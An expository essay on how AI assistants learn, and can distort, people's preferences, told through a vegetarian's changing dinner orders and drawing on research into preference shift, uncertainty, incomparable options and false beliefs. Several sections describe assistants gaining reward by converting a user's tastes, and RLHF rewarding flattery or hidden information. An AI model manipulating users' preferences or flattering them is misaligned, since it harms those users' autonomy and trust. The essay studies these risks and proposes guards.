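An assistant that suggests and preselects dishes, rather than only watching Mara choose, also affects what she wants. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A few chicken dinners the assistant proposed could therefore produce the taste it later detects. Kanwal and Tran also cite a randomised study before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

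Carroll and colleagues give a formal account of such influence. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task with many steps. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Their *dynamic reward* version adds cognitive states for the person, which cover anything that affects how they judge outcomes. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can now change the person as well as the world, and any cognitive state's reward function can be used to score any step, even if the person isn't in that state at the time.

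In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is never wants to see them, but exposure would turn him into someone who always does. Suppose the original Bob gives 10 points to each round in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to a round of conspiracies, and the converted Bob gives such a round 100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time will compare these totals:

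| Rounds | Leave Bob alone | Convert him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

From the third round on, the system gains by converting Bob. Nobody has to program it to manipulate him, because it learns to get high scores and Bob's preferences help determine his scores.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two versions of the person and a switch that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by making the switch, however large the one-off loss. Suppose the vegetarian Mara rates her dinners 6 out of 10, because few kitchens nearby cook vegetables well, and a Mara who ate chicken would rate hers 9. Converting her takes the assistant three weeks of irritating suggestions, during which she rates each dinner 3. The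 assistant loses 63 points in those weeks and regains them in the next three. By the end of the year it is 969 points ahead.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives, because conversion no longer has time to produce a benefit, but it can also create others. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues use simple invented examples, so they show that such incentives can arise, but not how often real assistants act on them.

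### Which Mara should the assistant serve?

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could side with any of several versions of her:

| Whose preferences count | Why serve them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self's | The assistant had not influenced them yet | It holds people to convictions they have given up |
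| The present self's | She is the one who lives through the moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| The later self's | People often judge better in hindsight | Any conversion succeeds if the converted person approves |
| Higher-order preferences, about what she wants to want | They take her own view of her temptations seriously | They can be vague or contradictory, and they change too |

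Serving a person's earlier self doesn't always prevent manipulation. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate living as one. An assistant that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can come close to serving the later self, since people judge an answer after it has affected them. That gives a system an incentive to flatter them or hide information.

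The numbers can't determine whether it is acceptable to influence someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues give Bob's case a new story with the same structure, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would approve of this.

They compare eight objectives, and each one either rewards some influence the person might reject or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no assistant. In both Bob's and Diana's cases, the only behaviour it allows is doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend inaction in real life, and that any assistant people use will influence them somehow.

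They propose to limit the influence. An assistant would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- it should not set her momentary wants, goals, identity and values against one another;
- she should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it;
- the assistant should shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a chosen baseline;
- it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate;
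- the less certain it is of her preferences, the more it should keep her options open.

Each constraint rules out something bad, but some have gaps. The assistant could end the conflict between Mara's principles and her appetite by wearing down her principles, and she might endorse the result afterwards, as the converted Bob would. The limit on influence should prevent this, but in Kanwal and Tran's formula it applies to the average of a person's possible future preferences, so an assistant that was equally likely to push her to either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged. Kanwal and Tran leave open the thresholds, the measure of distance and the baseline. They also acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works badly when addiction or discrimination has already shaped a person's preferences.

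In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines a personal adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become. The *Anchoring Problem* is whether the adviser should hold on to the values the user started with ("drop anchor") or follow whatever they now profess ("chase the horizon"). In his main example, a lapsed vegetarian much like Mara asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds the user of their vegetarian ideals, and the user replies that those ideals aren't theirs.

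Lang sees three explanations: the adviser's model may have been wrong, the user's values may have changed, or the user may be disowning values they still hold because living up to them is hard. A sincere user with good self-knowledge can separate the first two by saying "I never believed that" or "I no longer believe that". To detect the third, the adviser has to ask what prompted the change, what the user felt, and whether they have met equally demanding standards before. Lang treats a feeling of having betrayed oneself as evidence of weakness of will, and a feeling of distance from the old ideal as evidence of real change, but neither as proof. The adviser can question a revision but can't overrule the user's decision. It asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated, and leaves its models unchanged when the evidence is inconclusive.

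Lang's proposal is philosophical, and he has not tested it on users. It suits decisions about a career or a creed better than decisions about dinner, where few people would put up with an interview. An assistant that shapes someone's values will also usually do so a little at a time, and his standard of proof would subject small changes to the least scrutiny. Lang considers the danger that users will accept what the adviser tells them about themselves until it becomes true. He answers that advisers can influence people cautiously by default, and that advertisers, friends and politicians already influence everyone. But Mara relies on the assistant to judge whether her new tastes are really hers, which she doesn't rely on an advertiser to do.

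While Mara is competent to decide for herself, her present self has the best claim to choose tonight's dinner. As Lang points out, law and custom let people rewrite their wills, divorce and withdraw consent, which would make little sense if earlier selves had the last word. (Dementia raises the same dispute, but the person may no longer be able to settle it.) But an assistant can obey the present Mara without being rewarded for how pleased a future Mara will be. If it gets no reward for satisfying tastes that it created, it has much less reason to create them.

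Alice's case is harder because her first request was meant for the moment when she would make the second. The assistant could remind her of what she asked for and why, and then do as she says now. If she had also asked for a waiting period, the assistant should keep to it.

### Giving old orders less weight

When preferences have changed, the assistant should give old data less weight. A simple way is to choose a half-life. With a half-life of five orders, each order counts half as much as one placed five orders later, and the last five make up half of the total weight. Suppose a person orders five hundred vegetarian meals and then five chicken dishes. The share of chicken is 1% in a plain average, but 50% with a half-life of five orders, rising to 75% after five more chicken dishes. With a half-life of 100 orders, it would be only about 3% after the first five chicken dishes.

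A short half-life gives a brief craving more weight. If the five chicken dishes were only a craving, the estimate will still be 12.5% ten vegetarian orders later. Restarting from the estimated date of the change avoids choosing a half-life, but one false alarm then discards two years of evidence. Detecting a change can also take a lot of data. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier detection method, which served users poorly at first. A more selective approach is to revise each preference separately, since Mara probably still hates coriander even if she has started eating chicken. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit record of each preference and revises an entry, such as a favourite drink, when the user's feedback shows that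 it is outdated.

*PEARL* (2026), a paper on selective forgetting, simulated users, 75% of whom changed their preferences quickly over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. Every method did worse during the change. The paper's own method kept exploring in those rounds, and by the tenth round it was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always picked the option that seemed best. *PEARL* assumes that real preferences usually settle after a period of change. If Mara's do, the assistant should try more alternatives just after an apparent change and return to a longer memory once her orders settle.

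Discounting old orders is the wrong correction when preferences have not changed. It leads the assistant to mistake a craving for a new taste and to revise its model whenever the person's answers waver. If someone orders less curry because the price went up, the assistant should give the old orders the same weight as before and add the price to its model.

Giving recent choices more weight does the most damage when the assistant or a third party caused the change. Suppose a restaurant chain pays the app to put chicken at the top of Mara's menu. She accepts it a few times, the assistant gives those orders extra weight, and it starts to suggest chicken itself. The payment influenced her most recent orders the most, and the assistant is discounting the only record of what she chose before. Regular retraining may not help because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a person whose preferences have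 been shifted may express the new ones again.

An assistant can guard against this by keeping the old orders and recording what it suggested, what the app preselected and who paid for the placement. It can then compare the dinners Mara accepted with those she searched for herself. If only the accepted ones have changed, her ranking may not have changed. If both have changed, the assistant should tell her about the paid placement and ask what she wants. It should follow her answer for tonight's dinner, but that answer may itself be a result of the promotion, since the converted Bob would also say that he likes what he sees. So the assistant should also stop promoting chicken and see whether she keeps ordering it.

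## Is the person uncertain?

In the version where Mara has felt tired for months, she ordered the chicken to see what would happen. She may order it again on Thursday, go back to lentils on Friday and try the fish at the weekend. An assistant that waits for her to settle on a new preference could wait a long time, and one that assumes she knows what she wants will treat the variety as noise.

She doesn't know whether her diet is making her tired, which a doctor could help her find out. She also doesn't know whether she would still enjoy meat after two years without it, and she can only find out by eating some. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, call learning about the facts "institutional learning" and learning about one's own tastes "value learning". Finally, she hasn't decided how much her principles should count against having more energy, and she could still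 be undecided after learning everything about her health and tastes.

### Caution, sampling and wavering

Doubts about the facts make people cautious. Suppose Mara would value the satay vegetables at 5 if the sauce were safe, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it contains an oil that makes her ill, an outcome she values at −40. The expected utility of the dish is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −4, so she orders plain rice, which she values at 1. An assistant that assumes she knows what is in the sauce will conclude that she dislikes satay.

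Someone who is still finding out what she likes will sometimes choose a dish she expects to enjoy less. Suppose Mara rates curry at 5 and thinks a new fish dish is equally likely to be an 8 or a 0. The fish has an expected value of 4, so the choice rule favours the curry. But if she likes the fish, she can order it again. Over ten dinners, curry every night gives her 50 points, while trying the fish once and then ordering whichever dish is better gives her 4 + 9 × 6.5 = 62.5 on average. Even with only two dinners left, trying the fish gives her 10.5 points on average, compared with 10 for curry both nights. An assistant that scores each order separately will mistake her choice of fish for an error or a new favourite.

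If Mara hasn't decided how to weigh two considerations, she may order differently from the same menu depending on which one she is thinking about. A model with a lower choice precision, α, can fit both this wavering and the sampling. But it also predicts that both will continue indefinitely, whereas a person who is sampling usually stops.

### What an unlabelled soup can reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* shows that a person's uncertainty about facts can help an observer learn their preferences, provided that the person has settled how bad each kind of mistake would be. Laidlaw and Russell consider someone who makes many separate yes-or-no decisions. For each one, the person has some evidence about the right answer but can't see it. Saying yes wrongly incurs a loss of c, and saying no wrongly incurs a loss of 1 − c. Only the relative size of the two losses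 affects the decisions, so c, a number between 0 and 1, is enough to describe the preference.

If the probability that yes is right is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from saying yes and q(1 − c) from saying no. Yes is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. The person's preference is therefore a threshold, and an observer can look for the point where the answers switch.

Suppose the menu doesn't say whether the soups are made with meat stock. Mara thinks eating meat stock is four times as bad as missing a vegetarian soup, so her c is 0.8, and she orders a soup only when she is at least 80% sure it's vegetarian. A friend who hardly minds a little stock has a c of 0.3. If every menu were clearly labelled, both would order only the vegetarian soups, and no number of dinners would show which of them minded more. Without labels, Mara orders soups that are 95%, 85% and 82% likely to be vegetarian and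 turns down soups at 75%, 60% and 30%. Her threshold is therefore between 0.75 and 0.82, which means that eating meat stock is between 3 and 4.6 times as bad for her as missing a vegetarian soup.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions, where p measures how often the person faces probabilities close to the threshold. If the soups' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 74 soups are enough to estimate Mara's threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If clear labels settle nine soups in ten, p falls to 0.1, and the assistant needs 738. If they settle every soup, no number is enough. Nor can a cleverer method do much better, because the formula is within a constant factor of the best possible.

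The theorem also covers some people who decide badly. Mara might judge soups by their names and ignore what kind of restaurant she is in. If the assistant knows which evidence she ignores, it can recalculate the probabilities without that evidence and apply the same formula. If it doesn't know, it can still find the threshold under a further technical condition. But the number of decisions it needs then grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

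These results assume that the observer knows how likely each answer is to be right given the evidence, and that the person minimises expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that observers rarely know those probabilities in practice and that people may not maximise expected utility. If Mara is overconfident about a soup, the assistant will misjudge her threshold. If she hasn't decided how much she minds meat stock, she has no fixed threshold.

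### Watching someone learn what she likes

A person who is still learning her own tastes poses a different problem, because her early choices come from estimates she will later revise. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models this as a bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options and learns their value by trying them, while a robot assists. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, that work assumes the person is either nearly optimal or a greedy learner, and its results concern how to assist her without explicitly learning what she values.

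*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* takes up the second question. A learner chooses repeatedly and experiences the rewards. A predictor sees the choices but not the rewards, and has to estimate what each option is worth to the learner. The answer depends on how she learns. A *no-regret* learner's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks over time. A *Boltzmann* learner applies the choice rule with a fixed α to her current estimates, which approach the true values over time.

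| What the predictor tries to learn | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is best | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How likely she would be to pick each option under the choice rule | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| What every option is worth to her | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

"Guaranteed" means the predictor's average error shrinks towards zero. The entries are the same whether or not her choices affect the situations she will face later.

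The method behind the first guarantee is to predict that the learner's most recent choice is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor loses at most one point more than the learner. If Mara lost six points by experimenting over a hundred dinners, an assistant that copied her previous order every night would lose at most seven.

A simple example proves the impossibility. Suppose Mara orders curry every night. She might like every dish equally or like only curry, and in either case no other dish would have been better. However many times she orders curry, no estimate of her values can be close to both possibilities. The assistant can therefore send her curry tonight, but it doesn't know what she would want if the curry ran out.

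A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she keeps making mistakes, and she picks a slightly worse dish more often than a much worse one. A predictor that knows α can use how often she orders each dish to infer how much she prefers one to another. But her early orders distort those frequencies for a while. Suppose Mara orders curry and chicken five times each while she is finding out what she likes, then orders curry 90% of the time. The true value of α times the gap between the dishes is 2.2. If her later orders match that 90% rate exactly, an assistant that counts all her orders will estimate this value at about 0.85 after 20 dinners in total and 1.8 after 100.

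The two conjectures specify rates of improvement. A looser guarantee about the best option already follows from the bottom row, since an assistant that estimates every value to within 0.1 will pick a dish at most 0.2 worse than the best. All these guarantees depend on the learner eventually succeeding, and people may not.

Delaney and colleagues model a person, Alice, who has stable tastes that she doesn't fully know. She learns about a food by eating it, and never chooses one that she expects to dislike. Given enough time, she correctly learns her taste for every food she is willing to try, but she never corrects a mistaken aversion because she never eats the food. One of the authors, for example, had expected celeriac to be unpleasant, but liked it very much when she first tried it.

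Her choices therefore look unstable at first and then settle, possibly on the wrong ranking. If she would rate celeriac at 9 but settles for curry at 6, she loses three points at every dinner where she could have had celeriac, so she is not a no-regret learner. If by then she is confident that she dislikes celeriac, she has a false belief about herself. An assistant that copies her choices would learn only her habit. The model also implies that people with more experience are less likely to choose something new voluntarily, but more likely to be pleasantly surprised by it.

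This is a theory, and the evidence Delaney and colleagues cite for it is suggestive. In one experiment, people who chose repeatedly between gambles without seeing the outcomes kept making a well-known kind of inconsistent choice. They did so less often when they saw the outcomes.

### Two dishes she cannot rank

More experience won't help if there is no ranking to discover. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) calls two options incommensurable (others say "incomparable") when a person prefers neither but doesn't find them equal. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the student could have known exactly what each choice would achieve and still have found neither better.

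Philosophers detect such cases with the *small improvement test*. If Mara were indifferent between the curry and the chicken, adding a free dessert to the curry would make her prefer it. If she still can't say which she prefers, she was not indifferent to begin with.

A minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better. Wang disagrees but doesn't argue the point. On the majority view, some mismatches have no settled preference behind them, and an assistant that keeps collecting orders to find out what Mara "really" wants is looking for a preference that doesn't exist yet. She could still form one, as Wang notes that people often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they have a preference, without learning new facts.

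So an observed choice has at least three possible explanations. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between cities she couldn't rank, or may have started without a preference and reasoned her way to one. Wang argues that we cannot tell these apart from behaviour alone. Measuring how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options doesn't help either, because equality, ignorance and incommensurability can all produce an even split.

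*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a person who judges options by two separate standards and has no fixed exchange rate between them. When forced to choose, she uses a weight that varies around some average. Suppose the curry beats the chicken by 3.5 points on principle and loses by 3.5 on energy, and Mara's weight on principle varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She orders the curry whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time. If the curry comes with a dessert worth 0.2 points by both standards, the cut-off falls to about 0.47, and she still orders the curry only 61% of the time.

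Compare her with three other people. The figures show how often each would choose the first option in the pair:

| What is true of the person | Curry or chicken | Curry with dessert, or chicken | Curry with dessert, or plain curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both dishes equally and chooses very precisely | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Likes both equally and chooses with α = 2.3 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Cannot rank them and weighs them differently each night | 50% | 61% | 100% |
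| Has a definite ranking but is still guessing at it | 50% | 61% | 100% |

Adding the dessert identifies the precise, indifferent chooser. Offering the same curry with and without dessert identifies the noisy one, because Mara, unlike a noisy chooser, doesn't waver when one option is better by both standards. But the last two rows match in every column. In the last row, the person would arrive at one correct weight after a week's thought, and each night's weight is her latest guess at it. If her guesses have the same average and spread as the nightly weights of someone with no ranking to find, no menu can tell the two people apart.

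A learner that models Mara's preferences as a single ranking has to treat her wavering as error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* shows that a rational person who is forced to choose between incomparable options looks like someone of limited rationality, whose choices are noisier where the two standards disagree more. In the paper's version of the assistance game, a robot can act, do nothing or defer to the person. If the robot takes the person for a noisy chooser and is certain about her values, deferring is never its best option. An assistant could therefore overrule Mara on a question she hasn't settled because it mistook her wavering for carelessness.

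### Flipping a coin for a kidney

Letting people say that they can't decide seems likely to help, but that answer needs interpreting too. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependants. Sixty people had to choose a patient in all 15 questions. Another 62 could choose to flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

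| Treatment of the coin flips | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Nobody could flip a coin | 83% |
| Coins allowed, flips discarded | 89% |
| Coins allowed, each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

If people flipped the coin only when they found the patients equal, the last row should match the first. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both that hypothesis and the hypothesis that one can discard the flips. If the two groups were alike, about 71% of the answers recorded as coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient when people were forced to choose. Many people who decline to choose may therefore still lean one way.

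A person may decline to choose because the options are too close, because both are bad or both good, or because each is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues turn each explanation into a formula with a threshold. In the conflict version, for example, a person tends to be indecisive unless one patient is better on every feature by some margin. They also mention research in which people facing moral choices would rather leave the responsibility to someone else. When Mara tells the assistant "you pick", she might mean any of these, and only some are evidence that she has no preference.

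### When the record leaves the question open

An assistant built on a language model also has to notice when what it knows about a person doesn't answer a question. If Mara's profile shows only that she prefers both curry and omelette to soup, the assistant can't tell how she ranks curry against omelette. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B on questions of this kind in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They wrote matching questions about the same rankings, some answerable from the information given and some not, and asked each model each type of question 30 times.

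The models did much worse on the questions without an answer, and in several settings they got almost none of these right. They did best when an item was plainly missing from a list, and worst when they had to work out that the comparisons they had didn't settle the answer.

The models often filled the gap with an assumption. When they had to compare two bundles and neither was better item by item, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. They seldom said they were assuming this. An assistant would be doing the same if it inferred from Mara's love of curry that she would rather have one curry than a week of her next-favourite meals.

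When rankings were incomplete, the models erred in opposite directions. Claude and Gemini tended to give an answer that didn't follow from the rankings or to reject the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often called two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped, but it also led Claude to choose that option when there was enough information. Letting the models write code removed the errors caused by long lists. But when they used code on the unanswerable bundle comparisons and ranking tasks, their answers were always wrong, because they wrote their assumptions into the programs. Examples and explicit instructions not to assume anything didn't reliably fix the problem.

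Models released since then may do better. The tests also cover only gaps in the record. Mara's profile might not rank curry against omelette because nobody asked her, or because she has no ranking. A model that answers "not enough information" has detected the gap but still can't determine which explanation is right.

### Facts, trials and open options

If Mara lacks facts, the assistant should supply them before it draws conclusions from her caution. It can ask the kitchen about the satay sauce, and then see whether she still orders rice. For her tiredness, it can suggest a blood test, since she would probably learn more from that than from one chicken dinner. Once every soup has a label, though, her orders no longer show how much she minds meat stock. She is still better off with the labels, and an assistant shouldn't withhold information to find that out.

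If she doesn't know her own tastes, she needs room to try things. The assistant can mark the fish as a trial and give that order little weight in its estimate of what she likes. Her next choices are more informative, since returning to the fish suggests that she enjoyed it. Delaney and colleagues' argument is also a reason for the assistant to occasionally suggest a dish she has always avoided, in a small portion and with an easy way to refuse. Its suggestions can also create tastes, so it should count the dinners it suggested separately from those she chose unprompted.

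While a person is undecided, the assistant should avoid steps that are hard to reverse. Suppose Mara gets a weekly vegetable box from a farm with a long waiting list. She loses 2 points if the assistant keeps the subscription for another month and she doesn't want it, and 10 points if it cancels and she does. The assistant should keep the subscription as long as the chance that she will want it is above about one in six.

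If she has no settled ranking, the assistant should record that she ordered the chicken but not that she prefers it. Wang sketches a system that would do this by using several scoring rules with slightly different weights and reporting a preference only when they all rank the options the same way. Suppose three rules give principle weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The curry then scores 0.7 points below the chicken under the first rule, ties with it under the second, and scores 0.7 points above it under the third. Adding a dessert worth 0.2 points to the curry leaves the rules in disagreement, as the small improvement test requires. If the dessert is worth a full point, all three rules favor the curry.

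Wang hasn't tested this design, and someone would have to choose the range of weights. If the range is too narrow, the assistant will report preferences that Mara doesn't have, and if it is too wide, the assistant will hardly ever report one. He also points out that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice back to its driver. He thinks an arbitrary pick is appropriate for light choices, such as a holiday destination. Most dinner choices are light too, so the assistant can pick between two curries for Mara. Giving up being a vegetarian is a more serious choice, which the assistant should leave to her.

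## Does the person hold a false belief?

A false belief can make someone refuse a dish she would enjoy as easily as it can make Mara order real chicken. Nadia and Oskar both turn down the mussels at a restaurant where the mussels are perfectly safe. Nadia would value the dish at 3, but she once read a bad review and is sure that it makes two in five diners ill, which would cost her 10 points. Its expected value to her is

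3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1

Oskar expects no harm from the mussels. He values them at −1 because he doesn't much like them.

If the alternative is a salad that both value at 0, the choice rule gives Nadia and Oskar the same probability of ordering the mussels for any α, 1 / (1 + exp(α)). That is 27% when α is 1 and 5% when α is 3. Replacing the salad with another dish they value equally doesn't help, because the only fact about the mussels that the rule uses is their expected value, which is −1 for both. But actually serving the mussels would give Nadia 3 points and Oskar −1.

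Expected utility multiplies probabilities by values, so a learner can explain a refusal by a low value or by a pessimistic belief. Here, any value v and probability of illness p that satisfy v − 10p = −1 fit the refusal equally well. Someone who values the mussels at 1 and sees a 20% risk of illness would refuse them, and so would someone who values them at 9 and is certain of falling ill. An assistant that assumes everyone knows the mussels are safe will wrongly infer that both people value them at −1, as Oskar does.

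A household may also save little either because it is impatient or because it underestimates its future bills. Beshears and colleagues cite an official forecast that American health spending would grow by 7.2% a year from 2005 to 2015, and they think many households didn't know about it. At that rate, a bill doubles in ten years. Suppose two households each pay $5,000 a year for health care now and will pay $10,000 in ten years. Each saves the amount it expects to pay then, multiplied by the weight it gives to the future. An impatient household that foresees the $10,000 bill but gives the future half weight saves $5,000. A patient household that gives the future full weight but expects the bill to stay the same also saves $5,000. If both heard the forecast, only the patient household would save more.

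A false belief can even make a person's preference look like its opposite. In surveys that Beshears and colleagues cite, workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. Someone who puts all her retirement savings into that stock may therefore be trying to avoid risk, even though she appears to be seeking it.

### One order, four explanations

An assistant can infer a person's beliefs and preferences together by treating each combination as a possible explanation of their actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out the calculation for a series of actions. The observer gives each pair of a goal and a belief an initial probability, multiplies it by the probability of each action under that pair, and works out how the world changes between actions. The paper then simplifies the calculation by assuming that the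 person sees the world as it is, which rules out false beliefs. In the example of Mara's chicken, the assistant needs the version without that assumption.

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that Mara's tastes have changed since her last order at one in 1,000. It gives a 10% chance that she still thinks "chicken" means soya, because the restaurant stopped cooking with soya last month. If she still avoids meat, the chance that she orders the dish is 0.25% if she knows it is chicken and 89% if she thinks it is soya, as before. The figures for the case where she now wants meat are assumptions.

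| What Mara wants | What she thinks the dish is | Initial probability | Chance that she orders it | Probability after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meat | Real chicken | 89.9% | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| No meat | Soya | 10.0% | 89% | 96.6% |
| Meat | Real chicken | 0.09% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Meat | Soya | 0.01% | 50% | 0.05% |

A false belief is by far the most probable explanation. But suppose the restaurant has never served soya, and the initial chance that Mara expects it is only one in 1,000. After the same order, there is a 58% chance that she made a random slip, and a 21% chance each of a false belief and a new taste for meat. The order is almost equally probable under those last two explanations, so the assistant can't use it to tell them apart. It has to rely on what it already knew about the menu, much as people relied on background knowledge to explain a walker's detour into a doughnut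 shop.

### Learning the belief first

The table works because someone thought of soya. A person can be wrong about the world in far more ways than an assistant could list, especially when her actions have delayed effects. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, looked for a person's mistaken picture of how actions change the world, such as what a joystick does. In their model, the value of taking action a in situation s is

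Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, R is the reward for reaching it, V is the value of what can follow, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The average weights each possible next situation by the probability the person gives it, and those probabilities are her picture of the world, T. Under the choice rule, she is more likely to take actions with a higher Q.

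Standard inverse reinforcement learning puts the real T into this formula and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues do it the other way round first:

1. Record the person on several tasks with known goals, so that R is known.
2. Find the T that makes her recorded actions most probable, keeping it the same for every task.
3. Watch her on a task with an unknown goal, and infer R using the T from step 2 instead of the real one.

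Step 1 requires more than one task. If the learner has seen her head for only one target, it can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every button leads straight there. That explanation no longer works when she has several targets. Mara's dinner orders for other people provide similar tests. If she orders the "chicken" for her vegan sister, to whom she would never knowingly serve meat, the assistant learns what she thinks the word means and can reinterpret her own order.

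Reddy and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people. One had a false belief about what four movement buttons did on a grid of 49 squares. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning couldn't infer that person's rewards from their mistakes, but it inferred them accurately once it used the false belief. A rival method that estimated the belief and the rewards at the same time beat random guessing but did much worse than theirs. Another simulated person believed that inertia didn't exist and kept overshooting, and the method recovered exactly that belief.

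Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. Unaided players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and a belief that the game ran slower than it did best explained their play. The assistance program worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then issued the command that would come closest to that result in the real one. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

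The learned model was useful, but that doesn't prove that the players believed it. Someone who knew the true speed and reacted too late might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to think through. That would be incapacity, and explaining gravity to them wouldn't help.

The method also assumes that the learner knows how the world really works, that the person acts nearly as well as possible given her own beliefs about it, and that those beliefs stay the same. The last assumption may not hold, since someone who crashes forty times may well change her beliefs.

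Tasks with known goals aren't always available. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, instead infer the reward and the mistaken belief together from people's ratings of what a robot does. Unless something else determines one of the two, such a method depends heavily on its starting assumptions, for the same reason that nobody can tell Nadia from Oskar by their salad orders.

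### Two clips with the same ending

People often train robots by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the one they prefer. Their beliefs affect the choice because they also judge what would happen after each clip ends. Someone who only wants to win at chess may favour a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, and a system learning from that choice could conclude that the goal is to capture queens.

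Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give each clip a score with two parts:

score = sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final situation)

The rewards express the person's goals, and V is how well she expects things to go afterwards, rightly or wrongly. The learner fits both to her choices, then keeps the rewards and discards V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the rewards will match her goals if some reward function can express her preferences over whole futures and she judges each clip by the future she imagines following it.

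Two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and come back in on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The two people preferred different clips, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for such a small grid, to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because V was then the same for both and cancelled out.

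These simulated people chose exactly according to the formula, but real people may not. The method also handles only beliefs about what happens after a clip. If Mara watched a clip of someone eating the chicken and thought it was soya, the inferred rewards would reflect her mistake.

### Do beliefs change the feedback people give?

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, found that researchers had mostly just assumed that people's beliefs affect their feedback. They recruited 211 people, mainly students, to plan routes for an elf who had to cross a grid full of holes to fetch a cookie. Everyone had the same goal. Each participant saw maps of either grass or ice, then read that the ground was either stable or slippery, both chosen at random. Participants never saw the elf walk the routes, so they couldn't learn whether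 what they had read was true.

Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback by picking one of two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. Those who had read that the ground was stable rated the risk lower, by 1.3 standard deviations on grass and 0.9 on ice. People who rated the risk lower also favoured routes closer to those that suit stable ground. By changing the rated risk, the text shifted feedback by an estimated 0.59 standard deviations on grass and 0.33 on ice, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback.

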